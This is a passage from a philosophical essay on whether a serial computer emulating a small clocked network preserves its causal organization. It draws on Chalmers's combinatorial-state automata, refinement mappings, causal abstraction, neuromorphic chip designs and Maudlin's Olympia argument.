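Skipping these precautions can change the large-scale behaviour of a simulation. The best-known example concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated a grid of players who interacted with their neighbours and then, all at the same time, copied whichever player nearby had scored highest. Cooperators and defectors both survived indefinitely, in constantly changing patterns.

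Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary games and computer simulations*, repeated Nowak and May's experiment with one player updating at a time. They used a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators with a single defector in the centre at the start. Simultaneous updating reproduced Nowak and May's symmetrical pattern after 217 generations. When players updated one at a time, all of them were defecting within about a hundred generations. The same thing happened from any starting arrangement that contained at least one defector.

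They also updated players one at a time using out-of-date scores. Longer delays produced more cooperation in the long run, but the results did not simply become those of simultaneous updating. Double buffering also uses old values, but it takes them all from the same moment, unlike a delay for each player.

Huberman and Glance concluded that simultaneous updating can mislead scientists about natural systems, which seldom have a global clock. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) replied in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* that cooperation does not depend on simultaneous updating, and reported that their essential results also hold in continuous time. The dispute is about how robust cooperation is in such games, and it does not call into question the effect of updating in the 99 × 99 experiment.

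One processor can run either version of the grid. With double buffering, it reproduces the grid whose players all update together, and with in-place updating in random order, it reproduces the grid whose players act one at a time. The outcome depends on which values the program reads, so it is not evidence that serial hardware itself distorts a network's behaviour. In-place updating is a mistake for the three-unit network because that network has a clock, but it can be the more accurate method for a system in which no two parts ever change at the same moment.

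### Shared circuits in neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips, whose designs draw on the nervous system, can be only partly parallel. Most run networks of spiking neurons, which send one another brief signals when their internal state passes a threshold. The chips have many cores working at once, but each core may handle hundreds or thousands of model neurons. One circuit may serve several of these neurons in turn, which engineers call time-multiplexing.

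IBM's TrueNorth has 4,096 cores and a million digital neurons, according to its design paper, *TrueNorth*. Each core has 256 neurons (Carney 2017). A thousand times a second, a signal triggers the controller in each core to start processing spikes. IBM engineers have also patented cores in which several neurons share a circuit. *Multiplexing physical neurons to optimize power and area* (Alcarez-Icaza Rivera, Arthur and colleagues, 2015) describes a core circuit whose memory has a separate entry for each neuron. *Energy-efficient time-multiplexed neurosynaptic core for implementing neural networks* (Cassidy, Modha and colleagues) describes a related design. Such a core works much like the serial emulator, with lasting storage for each unit and a circuit that several units share.

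Each core in Intel's first Loihi chip has up to 1,024 neurons (Davies, 2018, talk). In each time step, the cores update their neurons and send out spikes, and then a synchronization signal ends the step. Its successor, Loihi 2, holds up to 8,192 neurons per core, according to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025). Intel's Hala Point system combines many Loihi 2 chips and supports 1.15 billion neurons on 140,544 cores, or about 8,200 per core.

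*The More the Merrier* (2026) describes the neurons on a Loihi 2 core as running "in parallel". That is accurate for a whole time step, since all of them advance by one step before the next begins, but it does not mean that each has its own circuit. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) reports that a time step lasts at least 200 nanoseconds and gets longer as the computational load increases. Steps would be expected to lengthen in this way if neurons had to share circuits, although traffic between cores could also contribute.

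SpiNNaker, another family of neuromorphic chips, is closer still to an ordinary computer. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) contrasts SpiNNaker's programmable cores, which run neuron models as software, with Loihi's dedicated hardware blocks for neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons). A SpiNNaker core with several neurons therefore works through them much as the serial emulator works through A, B and C, while other cores do the same for their own neurons.

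These chips blur Shiller's contrast between ordinary processors and hardware whose components have lasting roles, because a neuron can have a lasting place in memory without having its own circuit. The number of neurons that share a core is also adjustable. *The More the Merrier* describes a robot-control network of roughly 30,000 neurons that would in theory fit on four Loihi 2 cores. In practice, its many connections take up so much memory that it occupies 250 to 300 cores, with about 100 to 120 neurons on each. The compiler, which assigns neurons to cores, sometimes divides the network differently from one run to the next.

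If neurons lose their causal organization when they take turns on a circuit, the organization of the same network on the same chips would depend on how the compiler divided it, because two neurons might share a core in one run and have separate cores in the next. A critic can accept this awkward result, or can say that a lasting place in memory for each neuron is enough to preserve the organization. The double-buffered emulator would then preserve it too, because it has such a place for each unit.

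## Whether the emulator passes the definition

Chalmers requires both a lasting place in memory for each unit and a mapping under which every transition holds as a strong conditional. For the double-buffered emulator, the obvious mapping takes a 1 in the cell for A to "A is on" and a 0 to "A is off", and likewise for B and C. This leaves open when the mapping applies.

### Reading the cells at every moment

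If the mapping applies at every moment, the emulator fails. During a sweep from 100, the copying produces a mixed state, 000, before it reaches 001. This breaks two of the network's rules, because 100 should lead directly to 001 and 000 should lead to 000.

Changing the length of a transition does not help. If one microstep counts as a transition, 100 leads to 100, because the first three microsteps do not change these cells. If a transition takes six microsteps, the length of a sweep, the 000 in the middle of one sweep leads to 101 in the middle of the next.

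*Failed States (part 1)* (2019), a post on the personal blog Logos Con Carne, bases an objection to CSAs on this difference between how mental states follow one another and how a computer has to handle the change. The objection concerns what is possible, even for an idealized Turing machine. The next post, *Failed States (part 2)* (2019), argues that "illegal transitory states" in memory seem to break any exact match between the states of a brain and the numbers that represent them. The mixed 000 is such a state. The objection succeeds if an implementation has to match the automaton at every moment, but it is doubtful that the definition requires this.

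### Reading them once per sweep

Suppose instead that the mapping applies only when the counter is at 1, at the start of a sweep. The starred cells can then hold anything, since the machine overwrites them before it uses them. The mapping covers 64 of the machine's 384 joint states, eight for each state of the network. From each of the 64, six microsteps take the machine to a state that maps to the correct successor. This is true whether the previous sweep left the cells that way or someone set them by hand, so all eight transitions hold as strong conditionals. The three cells can also hold any combination of values, which meets Chalmers's requirement that the parts of a state vary independently.

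The mapping leaves out the other 320 states. Chalmers remarks that one need not map all of a system's internal states if some are unreachable from certain initial states. This covers 248 of the omitted states. For example, no undisturbed sweep brings the machine to a state in which the counter is at 4, the main cells hold 000 and the starred cells hold 111. The remark does not cover the other 72, which include the mixed 000, because the machine passes through each of them during some sweep.

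Another formulation in the same essay is more permissive. It requires grouping physical states into types and mapping formal states one-to-one to those types. Every formal state needs a physical type, but the wording does not require every physical state to belong to one. Chalmers treats the two formulations as equivalent and calls such details unimportant for his purposes, so he probably did not have an emulator's intermediate states in mind.

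A better reason for allowing the restriction is that a rule that counted every passing state would disqualify the parallel network as well as the emulator. When a real circuit switches, its voltage passes through values that count as neither on nor off, and no three circuits switch at exactly the same instant. When the network goes from 100 to 001, A switches off and C switches on. If A is slightly faster, the network itself is briefly in 000. Engineers ignore such moments because they read the units only after the signals have settled.

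The choice of when to look must still be limited, as the in-place program from the previous section shows. That program overwrites each unit as it goes. Starting at 010, its cells hold 110, 100, 101, 101, 111, 110, 110 and 100 after successive microsteps. Someone who picked the right moments could extract 010, 101, 111, 110 and 100, which are the network's first five states in the correct order. The program never reaches the sixth, 001, but a longer list of intermediate states would offer more chances to pick out a matching sequence. For the double-buffered emulator, the rule is to look whenever the counter is at 1. Whether the counter is at 1 is a physical fact about the machine, and the rule is the same for every state and every run, so nobody can adjust it to produce the desired answer.

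The definition also sets no limit on how long a transition takes, because a CSA specifies the order of the steps but not their timing. An emulator would pass whether each sweep took a microsecond or a year. Miłkowski, however, considers timing important in cognitive research.

### Setting B by hand

Strong conditionals also cover states that someone brings about by interfering. The network goes from 100 to 001 if left alone, but if someone sets B to 1, it is in 110 and goes to 100 instead. If someone sets the emulator's cell for B to 1 during a sweep that began at 100, the result depends on when the change happens.

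| When someone sets B to 1 | Cells after the sweep | What this matches in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Before microstep 1 | 100 | The successor of 110 |
| After microstep 1 or 2 | 000 | The successor of neither 100 nor 110 |
| After microstep 3 or 4 | 001 | The successor of 100, as if B had never changed |
| After microstep 5 | 011 | 001, with B switched on after the pulse |

In the second row, the machine has already computed the new A from B's old value, but it computes the new C from the changed value. In the third row, the change comes after all the computations, and microstep 5 erases it. In the last row, the change comes after the machine has copied B's new value, so it lasts into the next sweep.

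Each unit can safely change from the time the machine copies its new value until the time a computation next reads it. Of the six gaps between microsteps, counting the one between sweeps, A can safely change in four, B in two and C in one. Only the gap at the start of a sweep, where the mapping applies, is safe for all three. The second and third rows break none of the CSA's conditionals because they begin with the counter between 2 and 5, and those states do not map to anything.

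A critic may find this too convenient, because a disturbance in mid-sweep can disrupt the emulator's sequence of states, as it could that of Putnam's rock. But ordinary surroundings disturb a rock all the time, whereas a working memory cell keeps its value until the processor writes to it. Chalmers also leaves open whether strong conditionals may exclude extraordinary environmental circumstances.

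Clocked parallel circuits have a similar weakness. A signal from B takes time to travel along the wires and through the circuits that compute OR and XOR. A unit responds properly only if its incoming signal is steady for a short time before the pulse (the setup time) and a short time after it (the hold time). Suppose the network is in state 100, the wire from B to A is longer than the wire from B to C, and someone switches B on just before the pulse. The change may reach C in time but reach A too late. Then A computes 0 OR 0 from the old value of B, C computes 1 XOR 1 from the new one, and B computes 1 AND 0. The network goes to 000, the same wrong state that the emulator reached.

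Designers make the clock slow enough for signals to settle, so a circuit is normally vulnerable for only a small part of each cycle, while the emulator is vulnerable for most of it. This large difference in degree would matter if something often changed the units in the middle of a sweep. A network with sensors would have this problem, because an input could change after the processor had updated some units but not others. The usual solution is to copy all the inputs into separate cells at the start of the sweep, so that any later change takes effect in the next sweep.

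### Cells that take turns

The other kind of double buffering swaps two sets of cells (A1, B1, C1 and A2, B2, C2). If one reads only the set that the flag marks as current, an undisturbed run has no mixed states. So a serial machine need not pass through illegal transitory states.

The timing problem remains, however. If someone sets the current cell for B to 1 after the processor has computed the new A, the current set holds 110. After the flag changes, the current set holds 000, although the network goes from 110 to 100. So the mapping still has to apply only at the start of a sweep.

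Swapping also makes the region clause hard to satisfy, because the value of A moves between A1 and A2. One could count both cells as A's region and do the same for B and C. These regions do not overlap, but they do not determine the values by themselves. Suppose the first set holds 100 and the second holds 001. If someone flips the flag, A goes off and C comes on, although neither unit's region has changed. The flag helps determine all three values, which the region clause does not allow.

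Ignoring every second sweep would keep A in one place but produce the wrong automaton. The network alternates between 100 and 001, whereas a machine read only at every second step would seem to stay at 100 forever.

Virtual memory raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A program refers to a value by a fixed address, while the computer stores the value wherever there is free space and records the location in a pointer. On an ordinary computer, the operating system may move the emulator's cells between sweeps, even in the version that copies them. If this destroyed a machine's causal organization, what the machine implements would depend on a routine storage technique that has no effect on a program's results. Chalmers suggests two ways to relax the region clause for such cases.

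The first is a weaker condition of independence, which he does not spell out. It might require only that someone could change any one element without changing the others. The swapped buffers meet this condition, because changing the current cell for A leaves B and C as they were. But the watch and switch that falsely implemented the network's CSA also meet it. With the switch at 1, turning the watch from 1 to 4 changes the label from 010 to 110, which changes only A. A weaker condition would therefore still have to include some requirement about where the changes take place.

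His other suggestion is a two-stage definition. The physical system must implement a larger CSA under the usual conditions, and the larger CSA must have an appropriate mathematical relation to the original one. For the swapped buffers, the larger CSA has eight elements: six cells, the flag and a counter with four positions. Each has its own physical region. The second stage gives the network's state whenever the counter is at 1. The value of A comes from A1 if the first set is current and from A2 if the second is, and likewise for B and C. Four steps of the larger automaton then make one step of the network's. Chalmers likes this approach because the second stage handles pointers purely mathematically and raises no further questions about physical causation.

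He acknowledges that this makes the definition depend heavily on the second relation. The watch and switch, for example, implement a CSA with two elements, [clock, dial], in which the clock advances and the dial stays where it is. Each element has its own region. The table that paired clock and dial positions with states of the network is a mathematical rule for getting from [clock, dial] to [A, B, C], and it gets every transition right. If any rule were acceptable, the two-stage definition would admit the case that the region clause was supposed to exclude. The rule for the swapped buffers only locates a value that the machine has already computed, whereas the rule for the watch contains the network's entire behaviour, worked out in advance. To be useful, the two-stage definition would need a formal condition that distinguishes these two kinds of rule.

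Shiller gives two extreme examples of systems whose material changes at every step. In Neural Anthology, a company publishes a yearly atlas of the state of every neuron in one brain. The editors work out each new edition from a copy of the last, so the series of books goes through the brain's states. In Brain Pointer, a wall holds frozen brains in every possible state, and a computer moves an arrow from one to another. It compares pairs of brains until it finds one that could lawfully follow the current one. The frozen brains don't change, but "the brain that the arrow points to" changes as a living brain would. Shiller thinks such systems are intuitively very unlikely to be conscious, and concludes that functionalists should require some kind of integrity in the parts that play functional roles.

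The swapped buffers are much less extreme. The same two cells serve A for the whole run, and the flag has only two positions. Still, "the current cell for A" is an unusual sort of part. Shiller uses "carving" for a way of dividing a system into parts and states. In a concrete carving, each part is a real thing made of some of the system's material. An interpretive carving only gives conditions for when the system counts as having a certain part in a certain state, just as legal filings determine whether a company is bankrupt. In the copying emulator, A can be a concrete part, a single memory cell. With swapped buffers, A is closer to an interpretive part, because the flag determines which cell counts as A. A functionalist who accepts only concrete carvings may have to say that the two programs differ in causal organization, even though a programmer would choose between them based on speed.

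### What A and C cause by themselves

The locality clause requires that A and C being on cause B to come on, whatever state B was in. The copying emulator comes close to meeting this requirement, because the microstep that computes B's new value reads only the cells for A and C. But A and C turn B on only if the counter starts at 1 and the right program is in memory. Suppose A and C are on, B is off, the counter is at 3 and B\* holds 0. The processor has already passed the instruction that would have used A and C to compute B, so B is still off at the end of the sweep.

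Most causal claims depend on background conditions. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, and A and C switch B on in the parallel network only if the power is on and the clock is running. Chalmers suggests including programs among these conditions by treating a computer as a CSA with parameters, whose settings determine which other CSAs it implements. The emulator's stored program is such a parameter. The machine implements the network's CSA when the network's rules are in memory, and it would implement something else with other rules.

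The counter fits less well, because it changes during the sweep and its changes are part of how A affects B. Only its starting position has to stay fixed. From there, it goes through the same six positions whatever the cells contain, so it carries no information from one unit to another. In this respect it resembles the parallel network's clock.

A critic could object that the CSA formalism gives no reason to treat the counter as background. Sprevak complains that translating a Turing machine into a CSA loses the distinction between control and data, and the same happens here. In a CSA for the whole emulator, the counter is one more item on the list, and the next value of B's cell depends on it as well as on the other cells. But the distinction has a physical basis in this program, whatever the programmer intended, because experiments could show that changing A, B or C never alters the counter's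 course.

Serial programs also differ in how well they meet the locality clause. The program that saved memory by using a single extra cell, D, stores A XOR B in D and later computes B's new value as (D XOR B) AND C. The old value of B cancels out, so changing B before the sweep doesn't affect its next value, and A and C are enough to predict the result. But the processor has still used B, so it is less clear that A and C alone caused the result. This program passes if the clause concerns only what would happen under different conditions. If the clause also covers how the result is computed, the program may fail while the double-buffered one passes, even though both produce the correct state after every sweep.

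### One automaton in common, or all of them

The copying emulator satisfies the definition when the mapping is limited to the start of a sweep and the control state is fixed there, so it implements the CSA [A, B, C], just as the parallel network does. The two machines can still differ in other parts of their causal structure. Chalmers holds that every physical system contains many computational systems and that no physical object has a single canonical computation.

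The emulator also implements a CSA with seven elements, one for each of its six cells and one for the counter. The parallel network has no parts that play the roles of the starred cells and the counter. A more detailed CSA for the network could have an element for the signal on each of its six wires, and the emulator has nothing that plays those roles. Both machines implement [A, B, C] and whatever coarser automata follow from it, but they differ in their finer structure.

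No functionalist can require two systems to share every CSA. A neuron has ion channels, pores that let charged particles through its membrane, and a silicon replacement has no parts that interact as those do, but Chalmers counts the replacement as preserving causal topology. Requiring two systems to share just any CSA is too weak, because nearly all systems share trivial ones. They must share the CSA on which the mind depends, and we need a further argument to identify it.

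Chalmers considers a principle for cases where a cognitive system implements two FSAs, each sufficient to produce its behaviour, and the more complicated one implements the simpler. On this principle, the system's cognitive properties come from the simpler FSA, and the added structure is irrelevant. If the principle also holds for CSAs, it favours the emulator. The seven-element automaton implements [A, B, C], so its microsteps, starred cells and counter would be irrelevant.

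The same reasoning can go too far. If the network's only output were a lamp showing the state of C, the division into A, B and C would be irrelevant detail, because an FSA with eight unstructured states already determines what the lamp will do from every starting point. Chalmers notes that, by a standard theorem, any two FSAs with the same dependence of outputs on inputs implement a common simpler one, so the principle would give behaviourally equivalent systems the same cognitive properties. He concludes that functionalists must reject either the principle or FSAs as the basis of cognition. CSAs do not fully remove the difficulty, because a CSA with a single eight-valued element is an FSA in different notation.

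A defender of the emulator therefore needs a reason to dismiss the microsteps as detail that doesn't also apply to the units. Chalmers can appeal to the level that determines how behaviour comes about, which he places at the neurons or somewhat higher. A critic who accepts functionalism has to argue for a finer level that includes the wires or the time signals take, and explain why a mind would depend on it.

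## Refinement and causal abstraction as stricter tests

Chalmers's two-stage definition still needs a test for acceptable mappings that admits the emulator with swapped buffers and excludes the watch and switch. Computer scientists have two exact methods for comparing a detailed machine with a simpler one. Engineers use refinement mappings to prove that a program does only what its specification allows. Researchers who study causation use causal abstraction, which compares the effects of interventions on two models.

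### Refinement mappings

In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) describe a system by its possible initial states, its permitted steps and any further requirement, for example that it keeps going. Part of each state is visible, like the display of a clock, and the rest is internal. A refinement mapping is a rule that assigns each state of a detailed machine to a state of a simpler one. It must leave the visible part unchanged, take initial states to initial states, and take each step of the detailed machine to a permitted step of the simpler one or to no change. The resulting sequence of states must also meet the simpler machine's further requirement.

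A step that changes nothing in the simpler machine is a stuttering step. Abadi and Lamport give the example of two clocks that display hours and minutes but keep track of seconds internally. One advances one second per step and the other ten. Rounding the one-second clock's time down to the nearest ten seconds gives a refinement mapping to the ten-second clock, and nine of every ten steps are then stuttering steps.

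The double-buffered emulator has a mapping of the same kind. It reads the main cells while the machine computes and the starred cells while the machine copies. A sweep from 100 then looks like this:

| Microstep just completed | Counter | Cells the mapping reads | Network state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of sweep) | 1 | A, B, C | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | A, B, C | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | A, B, C | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | A\*, B\*, C\* | 001 |
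| 4 | 5 | A\*, B\*, C\* | 001 |
| 5 | 6 | A\*, B\*, C\* | 001 |
| 6 | 1 | A, B, C | 001 |

The network's whole step happens at microstep 3, when the machine finishes the last computation and the mapping switches to the starred cells. The other five microsteps are stuttering steps. The main cells hold the mixed state 000 after microstep 4, but the mapping does not use them at that point. So the mixed states are no reason to deny that the emulator matches the network at every moment, including the middle of a sweep.

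The mapping gives a network state for all 384 states of the machine, but some of those states lead to an incorrect step. Suppose the counter is at 3, the main cells hold 100 and the starred cells hold 110. Microstep 3 then changes the reading from 100 to 111, which the network does not allow. An undisturbed sweep never reaches this starting state. Lamport and Merz (2020) explain in *Prophecy Made Simple* that the condition on steps has to hold only for reachable states, those that can occur when the system runs as specified. If a run may begin with the counter at 1 and any values in the six cells, the emulator has 136 reachable states, and every step from them is correct.

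### What refinement ignores

Refinement constrains the order of whole states but not how long they last. If the emulator's power fails after microstep 2, the mapped state stays at 100 forever, which refinement permits as endless stuttering. Lamport and Merz regard this as an advantage because it lets engineers prove separately that a system never does anything wrong and that it eventually does something. A separate requirement that the machine keep going rules out the stopped emulator, but it doesn't limit how long a sweep can take.

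Refinement also doesn't test which part of a system affects which. The network PQR, whose states correspond one-to-one to those of ABC, refines ABC even though P and R depend on their own previous states. The watch and switch refine ABC too, since every tick takes them from one labeled state to the correct next one. If nothing in ABC counts as visible, even a rock refines it. ABC stays at 000 once it gets there, so mapping every state of the rock to 000 makes all the rock's changes stuttering steps.

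Abadi and Lamport assume that one already knows how to interpret the visible states, for example how a string of bits represents an integer. This assumption is usually safe in engineering, because an engineer knows which wires carry a circuit's output and can settle the interpretation before testing the circuit. A philosopher asking whether a machine has the organization of a brain cannot make the same assumption, because the interpretation is what is in dispute.

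Abadi and Lamport also show that when a correct machine has no refinement mapping, adding auxiliary variables to its description, such as a record of past states, often makes one possible. These variables need not correspond to anything in the machine. If only the states of A, B and C count as visible, one could add a counter and three starred variables to a description of the parallel network, then prove that the network implements the emulator's specification, even though the network contains no counter or starred cells. A refinement proof therefore shows that the specification permits the machine's behaviour, but not that the machine has the parts the specification mentions.

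### Abstract state machines

Abstract state machines (ASMs) are a formalism for describing the same algorithm at different levels of detail. Miłkowski gives their main axioms as follows: an algorithm determines a sequence of states for each input, each state is a mathematical structure, and a fixed, finite description determines the transitions between states. An engineer can begin with a general description and add detail in stages until the description specifies a working program.

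The network is easy to describe as an ASM with a single rule that updates A, B and C together. A more detailed ASM would have the six cells and the counter, with a rule that performs one microstep at a time. In his 2012 reply to the symposium, Chalmers accepted ASMs as a way to specify when a low-level machine implements a high-level one. They fit his two-stage definition because they can be used to specify how a detailed automaton relates to a simpler one. But they do not by themselves exclude a rule that does all the network's computation in advance.

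Miłkowski's objection about timing also applies to abstract state machines (ASMs), because they leave out hardware differences that affect a computer's speed. He recommends replacing the abstract description with a causal model of the mechanism, including the interventions that make it malfunction.

### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. In the three-unit network, setting B to 1 stops A and C from affecting B for that moment, but A and C still respond to B.

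Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use such models to define implementation. Let L be a model of the detailed system and H a model of the computation. A function τ (tau) translates states of L into states of H, and another function, ω (omega), translates interventions. For every intervention i that ω covers, the two models must satisfy

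τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

The left side is the state reached by intervening on the detailed model, running it and translating the result. The right side is the state reached by translating the intervention first and then running the simpler model. The condition requires these states to be the same. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for a narrower class of interventions.

Constructive abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues adapt from Beckers and Halpern (2019), also requires each variable in the simpler model to have its own set of detailed variables, with no overlap between sets. The simpler model can leave out detailed variables that belong to no set. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a hand-built neural network of thirteen units that implements a circuit with seven variables. Two of the circuit's variables correspond to pairs of units, and four units correspond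 to no variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks a similar simplification into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values.

Geiger and colleagues assume that a model has no causal loops, but the units of the three-unit network affect one another in both directions. One can remove the loops by using a separate variable for each unit at each pulse, and for each of the emulator's cells after each microstep. The variable for A at a given pulse then corresponds to the main cell for A at the start of the matching sweep. The mapping leaves out the starred cells, the counter, and the main cells at all other times, just as the mapping for the hand-built network leaves out the four units.

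At the start of a sweep, one can leave each of the three units alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which gives 27 possible interventions. The emulator computes the right successor for any values in the main cells, so the two machines reach the same next state under every intervention and from all eight starting states. They still agree if someone intervenes again at the start of a later sweep. The emulator therefore passes when interventions come only at the start of a sweep.

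This test serves the same purpose as Chalmers's region clause, but it requires only that one can change A without changing B, wherever they are stored. Sprevak objected to the region clause with the case of a machine that stores values in one place at different frequencies. Those values can count as separate variables if one can alter them separately. The swapped buffers also pass, provided that the flag's starting position is fixed, since A then corresponds to cell A1 at one pulse and A2 at the next.

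The emulator that saves memory by using the single extra cell D also passes, since it computes the same successors from the same starting values. Constructive abstraction depends on the effect each unit has on the others from one pulse to the next, regardless of how the machine produces that effect, even if one processor produces all of it.

### Interventions in the middle of a sweep

The emulator fails if interventions can come at any microstep and changing a main cell always counts as changing its unit. For example, setting B to 1 just after microstep 1 of a sweep from 100 leads to 000, which is not the network's next state with B on or with B off. The nearest match in the network is an intervention on a wire that fixes the signal from B to C at 1 while A still receives B's true state, which would also lead to 000. A model with variables only for the units cannot represent this intervention.

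Constructive abstraction does not require considering these interventions, because it covers only interventions on detailed variables that have a counterpart in the simpler model, and the cells in mid-sweep have none. A critic has to explain why those cells should have a counterpart. Pointing out that someone could interfere mid-sweep is not enough, since clocked parallel circuits have the same weakness. A critic could argue that a brain has no moments when outside influences can safely be ignored, so a model of its organization must allow for interference at any time. That argument would also count against a clocked parallel network, though less heavily.

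A more permissive answer is that someone who sets B to 1 after microstep 1 could also set A\* to 1, the value the machine would have computed from the new B. The sweep then ends at 100, the state that follows 110 in the network. Geiger and colleagues allow such complex interventions through translations, which re-divide a system into new variables without losing information. One could replace A\* with a variable E that records whether A\* differs from B OR C. Setting B while leaving E alone then changes A\* whenever the new value of B requires it. With similar variables for the other microsteps, the emulator would respond correctly to an intervention at any time.

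The problem is that the experimenter now does some of the machine's work. In the network, A responds to the change in B through the wire between them. In the altered emulator, the person who changed B also works out how A should respond and corrects A\* by hand. The definition of E contains the rule for A. A defender can say that this only repeats an operation the processor has just performed, and that the table for the watch and switch supplies much more. Still, if a translation can do part of the machine's work, the formalism doesn't prevent another translation from doing all of it.

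### How unlimited translation trivializes the test

Geiger and colleagues define implementation as "abstraction-under-translation", meaning that a system implements a computation if some permitted translation of the system has the computation as a constructive abstraction. They allow translations because trained neural networks usually spread information over many units, so that no group of units corresponds to one variable of an algorithm. They leave open which translations to permit.

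In one of their examples, a subject sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". A simple algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In earlier work on a neural network trained for this task, Geiger and other colleagues could not match the algorithm's intermediate results to particular units. They found the algorithm's causal structure after they rotated the space of the units' joint activity, which means describing that activity with new axes.

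The network PQR is a smaller example of what translations can do. Without a translation, it is not a constructive abstraction of anything like ABC, because two of its units depend on their own previous states. But C is on exactly when P and R differ, so P, Q and R can be translated into A, B and C. Switching A on while leaving B and C alone then means changing P and R together. Once translated, PQR passes the test. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case, a circuit that computes its final answer in one step and never stores the result for the second pair. A translation turns it into the circuit that compares each pair separately. They acknowledge that many people would deny that the first circuit really carries out the second one's algorithm.

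If any translation is allowed, the watch and switch also pass, provided they have enough positions. One can re-sort their joint positions into three on-off variables that follow the network's rules and a fourth variable that records everything else. If no translation is allowed, they fail, because they provide only two variables at each tick and the network has three units.

| System | Refinement mapping | Constructive abstraction | Abstraction with any translation |
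|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator that copies | Passes if undisturbed | Passes at the start of a sweep | Passes |
| Emulator that swaps buffers | Passes if undisturbed | Passes if the flag's starting position is fixed | Passes |
| PQR | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Watch and switch | Passes | Fails | Passes with enough positions |

Some systems fail even the most permissive version of the test. One sweep of the program that overwrites units in place maps the eight states of its cells to only three, whereas one pulse maps the network's eight states to six. No translation can make the two match, because renaming states does not separate those the program has merged.

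Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if one permits every translation, any layered neural network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, provided four conditions hold. The set of possible inputs must be countable, each layer must be in a different state for every input, and each layer must be able to produce every output. The network must also be large enough, with its layers in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

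The condition about different inputs explains much of the result. A layer that is in a different state for every input has lost no information, so a complicated enough translation can recover the input and carry out the algorithm's steps itself. Chalmers met the same problem with FSAs, when adding a tape recorder that stored all its inputs let a machine implement too many of them. Here the problem arises even though the definition already includes separate variables and interventions. The theorem covers only interventions that set values the network would produce for some input.

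Sutter and colleagues also trained translations of different complexity. They tested each one by giving part of a network the value it would have had for another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. One task was to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. With complex non-linear translations, the predictions were correct every time for language models with random, untrained settings. They were also nearly always correct for versions of the smallest models, which never learn the task. These models could not do what the algorithm does, so much of the apparent structure must have come from the translation.

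The complexity of the translation was still informative. As the largest model learned the task, simpler translations became sufficient, and a linear one came close to a perfect score only when training was complete. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, not that anyone can find it. In a separate experiment with the paired-objects task, even complex translations scored only about 50 percent for an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object and does everything else in a single step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the translations they used.

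They conclude that there is no principled way to balance a translation's accuracy against its complexity. The emulator passes the test without a translation, as long as interventions occur at the start of a sweep, because each unit already has its own cell. The choice of balance therefore does not affect the emulator, and the triviality result gives a critic no direct argument against it. The result is a bigger problem for the critic's opponents when they claim that a machine has a brain's organization even though its parts do not correspond to neurons.

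### Limits on the mapping

Geiger and colleagues accept the triviality result and keep their broad definition. In their view, a translation that lets someone control a system in the way an algorithm predicts is enough for implementation, but some implementations explain more than others. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further learning. If a child succeeds with pairs of shapes and faces by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows. A contrived translation that fits only the cases already observed gives no reason to expect this.

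This helps scientists choose between descriptions, but it is an awkward basis for a theory of consciousness. Geiger and colleagues hold that good explanations depend on the goals, interests and background knowledge of the people who use them, but whether a machine has experiences presumably does not. Someone who accepts organizational invariance therefore needs a limit on mappings that comes from the system itself.

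Miłkowski requires an explanation to identify the parts of a mechanism at a lower level, independently of their roles in the computation. This excludes Putnam's rock, because nothing in a physical description of the rock joins the ranges s5 and s7 into one state. The emulator's main cells easily meet this requirement, since an engineer could identify them without knowing what they represent. The refinement mapping meets it less clearly. Under that mapping, A is on when A's main cell holds 1 and the counter is between 1 and 3, or when A\* holds 1 and the counter is between 4 and 6. Miłkowski allows a part to be spread over several places, so the two cells might count as one part, but only if the circuitry gives some reason to group them.

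Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini propose a different limit in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). On their robust mapping account, physical states must carry neither more nor less information about the unfolding computation than the computational states they stand for. The watch and switch appear to fail this test because they carry more. The network can reach 101 from either 010 or 011, and its present state does not show which came before. The state of the watch and switch does, because the dial is at 1 in the first case and at 2 in the second.

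The copying emulator appears to meet this condition at the start of each sweep, because the starred cells then match the main ones and no trace of the previous state remains. During the copying, however, some main cells still hold old values. With swapped buffers, the whole previous state stays in the other set of cells until the next sweep overwrites it. If the physical state includes the entire memory, the swapped-buffer emulator carries too much information and fails. If it includes only the current set, the emulator can pass, but the account then needs a rule for which parts of a machine's memory to leave out.

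## Counterfactuals, idle machinery and skipped updates

Under both Chalmers's definition and causal abstraction, whether a machine reproduces a network's causal organization depends partly on what it would do in states it may never enter. An emulator that only alternates between 100 and 001 must still go to 100 if it is put in 110. This requirement excludes rocks and recordings, but it has the odd consequence that if a toothache depends on the brain's organization in this sense, it depends partly on connections that do nothing while the tooth aches.

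### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that this consequence refutes computational theories of consciousness. He thinks any such theory must make two claims. The first is that for every type of experience there is a program and an input such that any machine running that program on that input has the experience while it runs. The second is that a system has an experience only if it is performing some nontrivial computation. He adds the supervenience thesis, which is that what a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period. An inert object that never interacts with the system can therefore neither give it an experience nor take one away.

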